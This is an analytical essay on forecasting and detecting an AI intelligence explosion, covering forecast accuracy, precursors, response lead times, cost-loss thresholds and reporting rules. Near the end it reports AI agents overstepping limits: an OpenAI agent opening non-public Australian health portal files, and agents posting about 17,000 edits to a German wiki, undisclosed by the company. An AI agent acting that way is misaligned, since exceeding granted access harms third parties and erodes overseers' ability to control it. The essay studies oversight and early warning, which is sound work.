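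Forecast dates have sometimes moved later while AI improved, as the Metaculus median did around 13 of the 30 model releases in Andrews and Farboodi's bond study. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic all moved their dates later during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, before Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Moving a date later can be reasonable even when AI has improved. A forecaster who expects a test score to rise by 20 points in a year and sees it rise by 15 has learned that AI is improving more slowly than she thought. A group's median can also move because different people take part.

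Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and most of them have been too low. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it that July, so their forecast had a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

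Todd found the same pattern in his own forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, so they were not too cautious about everything.

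The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores but too low on revenue. The same people gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their accuracy on benchmarks is only a modest reason to take the earlier date seriously, because one good year doesn't show that anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive.

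The misses are also less independent than they look. With 20 well-chosen medians, the chance that all turn out too low is about one in a million if the questions are unrelated, but one in two if a single hidden factor, the general pace of AI, decides them all. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some experts see the record as one big error that may later reverse. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI. The second explanation looks somewhat more likely, because forecasters kept making the same mistake from 2022 to 2026 despite several chances to correct it.

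Prominent public predictions have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and only one, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site collects the loudest claims, many of them will be overconfident. Todd's impression is that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

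*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had changed with the scenario and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. METR's report then implied that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. The scenario therefore had most quantities changing too fast, but it may have been too slow on the one most closely connected with an intelligence explosion.

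### How the two approaches differ

A date forecast can use everything the forecaster knows, including trends, theory and private impressions, but readers can't tell which of these produced the date. A forecast from precursors uses a few named observations. Anyone can check whether they have occurred, but other evidence doesn't change the forecast, even if it is important.

Date forecasts extend much further ahead than anyone has been shown to forecast reliably. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The panel's median date for AGI, by contrast, is 24 years away. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead. Watching for precursors gives shorter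 notice, so it does little to help someone plan for 2045.

A forecast of 2050 is also hard to score in 2026. The AI Futures Project's model included predictions for the years before the dates it forecast, so its authors could discover an error early. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. If METR's figures are right, this speedup has happened, and the forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. A good record on precursors still wouldn't test the most important claim, that an explosion follows them.

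A forecast is harder to score when it depends on conditions. If companies pause training for part of 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of that year, Lifland and colleagues can fairly reply that their forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown.

Precursors are usually easier to define than AGI, so there is much less room to argue about whether a model completes 80% of METR's eight-hour tasks than about whether AGI exists. But the narrower measure may also be less informative about the world. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. According to his analysis, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models complete at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

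A date forecast with a faulty model may look reasonable until it passes, but mistakes in a list of precursors tend to become apparent sooner, often because the signs appear in the wrong order. Someone who relied on the AI Impacts survey would have expected AI to surpass people at every task before it solved a Millennium Prize Problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that fully checking the proof could take years. If the proof holds, either AI already surpasses people at every task, which few people believe, or the expected order was wrong.

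### Combining a date with a precursor

The two approaches work best together. A date forecast gives a starting probability, and a precursor changes it. Suppose a date forecast implies a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will start within two years, and a precursor appears in 80% of cases where an explosion is coming and 30% of cases where it isn't. Observing the precursor would then raise the probability from 20% to 40%.

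Of 1,000 such cases, 200 would end in an explosion, and 160 of those would show the sign. The sign would also appear in 240 of the other 800 cases. It therefore appears in 400 cases, 160 of which end in an explosion, so seeing it raises the probability from 20% to 40%. If the sign doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 7%, because 40 of the remaining 600 cases still end in an explosion.

Both rates are guesses. The 80% can't be measured because no explosion has happened yet. Past years are weak evidence for the 30%, which is how often the sign will now appear without an explosion following, because AI could do hardly any research in most of those years. The table keeps the starting probability at 20% and shows how much the answer depends on the guesses.

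| Sign appears when an explosion is coming | Sign appears in 10% of other cases | In 30% | In 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 56% | 29% | 17% |

In the bottom right corner the sign *lowers* the probability, because it is more common when no explosion is coming.

Several precursors can also amount to a single piece of evidence if they share a cause. If a second precursor had the same rates as the first and was independent of it, seeing both would raise the probability to 64%. But if both simply reflected heavier use of AI by programmers, the second would add no information and the probability would stay at 40%.

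The AI Futures Project gets its rates from a model that generates many possible histories of AI development, rather than guessing them directly. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those histories, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most histories that reach 1.7. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

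This method applies the evidence consistently, but it relies on a model that had just failed to predict that evidence. If the model is wrong, the few histories that fit the evidence may be a poor guide to what comes next. If the model is mostly right, METR's estimate may be too high, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. A forecaster who takes both the model and the measurement seriously should probably use a figure somewhat below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

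Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. He argues that AI companies had been describing this kind of pace for months, so anyone who had believed them would have learned little from METR's report. Many of the people who brought their dates forward in November were reacting to that one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also describes the people sounding the alarm as a small community. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

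### Conditional forecasts

Where there are no past cases, forecasters can make conditional forecasts. They estimate how likely the precursor is to appear by a certain date, how likely an explosion is if it appears, and how likely an explosion is if it doesn't. In the example, the answers would be 40%, 40% and about 7%. Together they must give the original forecast of 20%, as they do here (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 7% ≈ 20%). A forecaster who says 20% overall, but 40% with the precursor and 20% without it, has contradicted herself.

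Forecasts conditional on a precursor can reveal disagreements that forecasts of a date hide. Two forecasters might both give an intelligence explosion a 20% chance within two years, but one gives it 40% if the precursor appears and 7% if it doesn't, while the other gives 21% and 19%. They disagree about how much the precursor would change the probability, and they could debate that before it appears.

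The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has begun to supply some of these pieces. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that one survey asked about AI research and development because some experts expect AI-driven improvements there to cause an explosion of capabilities. Another survey asked what would follow from rapid progress. The answers, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, include a ten-year increase in life expectancy, which nobody can score as a forecast unless rapid progress happens.

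A good map of precursors could require thousands of conditional forecasts, which people would find tedious to make but AI systems could make at low cost. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting competition, in September 2026. But about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute had found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there think current systems are still worse than superforecasters on conditional questions. The systems have also underestimated AI progress, just as people have. Telling a system to adopt the view that advanced AI is near doesn't help, because it raises all its estimates without working out what the view implies.

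Policymakers often want to know what would happen if they intervened, which is harder to forecast. Suppose forecasters think an intelligence explosion by 2030 is more likely if AI companies pause training in 2027. This might be because companies would pause only if they saw an explosion coming, rather than because pausing would cause one. A conditional forecast is good enough for a warning, just as smoke can warn of a fire without causing it, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether to order a pause.

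One way round this is to divide the question further, for example by asking about a pause separately for cases where companies had seen alarming results beforehand and cases where they hadn't. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can make this distinction in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure how often each outcome follows.

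## What detection limits mean for early warning

A warning is early only if it leaves time to act. Someone has to detect the change, a government or company has to decide what to do about it, and the response takes time to carry out. The response will be ready before the event only if

detection delay + decision time + response time < time from the start of the change to the event.

Suppose an intelligence explosion takes 19 months, the average in Li and colleagues' random model when every improvement is a doubling. If detecting it takes 9 months, deciding what to do takes 3 and preparing the response takes 6, the response is ready a month before the explosion. If the decision takes 5 months instead, the response is a month late. So even if nobody can detect acceleration any sooner, a government can gain time by deciding faster or by preparing its response beforehand.

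Faster AI research may not make decisions faster. Forethought imagines a century of technological progress happening in ten years while people think and talk at their usual speed. On that timescale, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the American government had had to decide in 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". In Chan and colleagues' illustration, AI research becomes about eleven times as fast within 17 months. At that pace, AI research would advance as much during a six-month public consultation as it does in five and a half years today.

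### The lead-time rule

In Li and colleagues' model with doubling-sized improvements, there is always a 5% chance that the explosion comes within 2.148 times the expected wait for the next doubling. If a response takes Δ months, including the decision, and must be ready with 95% probability, it has to begin while the expected doubling time m is still long enough:

m ≥ Δ / 2.148.

For a twelve-month response, m must be at least 12/2.148, or about 5.6 months. The illustration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the deadline has already passed by the day AI takes over all the research. A response that began that day would have an 86% chance of being ready in time.

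The table applies the rule to later stages of the same illustration, which is not a forecast.

| Doublings since full automation | Expected time to next doubling, months | Average time left, months | Longest response ready with 95% probability, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 19.0 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.85 |

The observer in Li and colleagues' detection test needs nine doublings to reach a decision. By then, a response meets the 95% standard only if it takes less than four weeks.

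Smaller improvements make the date more predictable, so a response can start later. If each improvement is 1%, a twelve-month response can start as late as when the pace reaches one doubling in 3.5 months. The model reaches that pace about four months after full automation, but the detection test takes 6.6 months. A twelve-month response therefore has to begin before the test can confirm the acceleration, even in the version of the model that is easiest to monitor.

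If a government does ten of the twelve months' work beforehand, the remaining two months' work can wait until just before the sixth doubling. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare in advance like this and activate their plans as evidence appears. They suggest writing emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress and finding safe ways to use AI in government so that officials can respond faster.

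### Why the trigger is a pace and not a date

In the model, the time left depends only on how quickly improvements are arriving now. The twelve-month response has to begin when the expected doubling time falls to 5.6 months, whatever the year. A government that had scheduled its response for 2030 would be two years late if that happened in 2028 and five years early if it happened in 2035.

The 5.6-month figure is unsuitable as a real alarm, though, because it refers to doublings of software quality when AI does all the research. METR's time horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but it measures the length of tasks, and people still direct much of the research. Comparing the two numbers would wrongly suggest that the deadline has passed.

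The right trigger also depends on the returns ratio r. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Across that range, the smooth feedback equation implies that a twelve-month response must begin before the doubling time falls below a threshold of 1.7 to 7.6 months.

Even the current pace can be hard to measure. If each doubling depends on one lucky discovery, a single wait of 5.6 months is compatible with an expected wait of about 2 to 109 months. One doubling is enough to estimate the pace to within about 20% if it consists of seventy small improvements.

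### How sure to be before acting

Since waiting for proof can use up all the time, people may have to act on a probability. The cost-loss rule, which is widely used in weather forecasting, gives a threshold. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid if the event came, and p the probability of the event. Acting costs C either way and saves L with probability p, so it is worthwhile if pL exceeds C, or

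p > C / L.

Suppose a farmer can protect an orchard from frost for $1,000 and would otherwise lose $20,000 of fruit. She should act whenever the chance of frost is above 5%. On nights when the chance is just above 5%, about nineteen alarms in twenty will be false, but protecting the trees still saves money on average. If she waited for a higher chance of frost, she would have fewer false alarms but lose more fruit.

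The same reasoning supports graded triggers for AI instead of a single alarm. The costs and losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if an explosion is coming | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports to a regulator | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | 5 | 200 | 2.5% |
| One-month pause of the largest automated research projects | 60 | 400 | 15% |
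| Year-long halt | 240 | 800 | 30% |

In the previous section's example, a forecaster gave an explosion a 20% chance, which rose to 40% if a precursor appeared and fell to about 7% if it didn't. With these invented numbers, a 20% chance justifies every measure except the halt. Seeing the precursor would justify the halt too, while not seeing it would justify only the reports and the evaluators.

Steps that are easy to reverse tend to have low thresholds because a false alarm does little harm. A company can stop sending monthly reports as soon as the danger seems to have passed, but it can't get back a year of halted research. Early reports can also improve the evidence for later, more disruptive decisions. But a step with little downside isn't always worth taking. If nobody reads the reports and they avoid a loss of only 2 units, their threshold is 50%.

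The threshold for a slow response rises as time runs out, because a late response avoids less harm. If a halt has only an even chance of taking effect in time, it avoids an expected loss of 400 instead of 800, and its threshold rises from 30% to 60%. An observer who waits for better evidence may therefore become more confident of an explosion and still have less reason to act.

The loss avoided also depends on whether the response works. In one example by Li and colleagues, a company moves a growing share of its AI workforce to oversight, which slows the explosion to ordinary exponential growth. Oversight still falls behind, because in the long run it only doubles each time AI capability quadruples. A government that measured success by whether the growth rate had stopped rising would miss this widening gap.

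### The case against early triggers

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that halting AI research when no explosion is coming would delay progress, which could include medical cures. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow research at every company except one it favours.

False alarms also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. If each one cut the chance of a response by a fifth, about a third of the original chance would remain after five. A full calculation would add this lost credibility to the cost of acting, which raises the threshold. The farmer can ignore this effect because she doesn't have to persuade anyone else to protect her trees.

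The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because if one company halts and others continue, the explosion may happen somewhere else. Suppose this reduces the loss avoided by a year-long halt from 800 to 200. The halt itself still causes a loss of 240, so no probability is high enough to justify halting alone. A public alarm could also encourage rivals to speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an explosion would widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind, which increases the reward for being first.

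An agreement to halt together would restore much of the benefit, but each side would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare tools for verifying such agreements and to establish norms for reporting early-warning indicators to one another. These tools and norms take time to develop, so the work has to begin well before anyone wants to use them.

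These objections are much stronger against halts than against reporting, because a company can report what it is doing without falling a year behind its rivals. Reporting can still harm a company commercially, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence from METR's November report. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of this problem.

### Delays in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how slowly information can reach people who might act on it. A warning of an intelligence explosion might have to go through the same channels, although neither incident was one.

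On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal. The company told the government on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened between those dates from documents the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. The company's email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later.

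| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 |

The total is 92 days. It would have fallen to 66 if a law had required OpenAI to report within three days of its internal record. To shorten it much further, the company would have had to find the incident sooner. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings earlier, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*.

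People might have acted faster on a more alarming incident than this one, in which OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But this incident was easy to recognise once someone examined the right records. Recognising an accelerating trend requires a statistical judgement, which experts could dispute for months.

The government then reviewed what had happened. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, 144 days after the access. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, the first doubling after full automation would take less time than that. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that one recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations don't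 create a reporting duty or set a start date.

In the other incident, the public learned from outside researchers that OpenAI's agents had written to external websites in the spring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. It promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour within weeks.

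The researchers could reconstruct that incident because the agents had left traces on a public website. Faster research inside a company might leave no comparable trace.

### Who can see the data

Chan and colleagues warn that an AI company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, because companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but these are incomplete and use different measures.

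Existing rules do not close these gaps. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems used for research inside a company or don't specify which indicators the company must report. They cite California's and New York's laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

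The reports that Chan and colleagues propose would serve three purposes. Figures on how a company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI systems that do research would improve estimates of r. Figures on automation and the pace of progress would help detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Reports of incidents, and of how the company decides to give AI systems a larger role, would show whether people still have control. Chan and colleagues think the strictest requirements should apply to companies whose systems are best at AI research, so a small company using last year's models might face few of them.

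Toby Ord suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times. He particularly wants figures for pre-training, which builds a new model from scratch, and for later reinforcement learning in which a program can check the model's answers. Unlike doubling times, these figures would show how soon the next turn of the feedback loop could finish.

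Generation times could also give some advance notice. Chan and colleagues say that large training runs can currently take three months or more. If a company had to tell a regulator when it started one, the regulator would know about the new model months before it existed. A useful rule would also have to cover improvements to finished models, which can be much quicker. Generation times could not confirm or rule out an explosion, but a regulator could use them to decide how quickly it might need to respond.

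How often companies report also matters. If they report every three months, a change can go unreported for up to three months. That delay is tolerable when there are 9.7 months to respond, as at the start of the illustration, but after three doublings it could use up most of the 4.3 months available. A rule could instead require a new report whenever a company's software had become 20% more efficient. Regulators would then get about four reports per doubling, however fast the doublings came.

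Evaluators who work inside a company would not have to wait for its reports. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development…* (2026). Chan and colleagues compare this kind of arrangement to the work of the US nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the federal agency that supervises national banks.

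An evaluation can be slow even when the evaluators have access. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the speed-up at Anthropic, about as long as the third doubling takes in Chan and colleagues' illustration. Permanent evaluators could work faster because they would already know the data, but they would also need permission to tell someone outside the company what they had found. If that person had no authority to act, or had not agreed beforehand what evidence would be enough, arguing about the decision could easily use up the time saved on detection.
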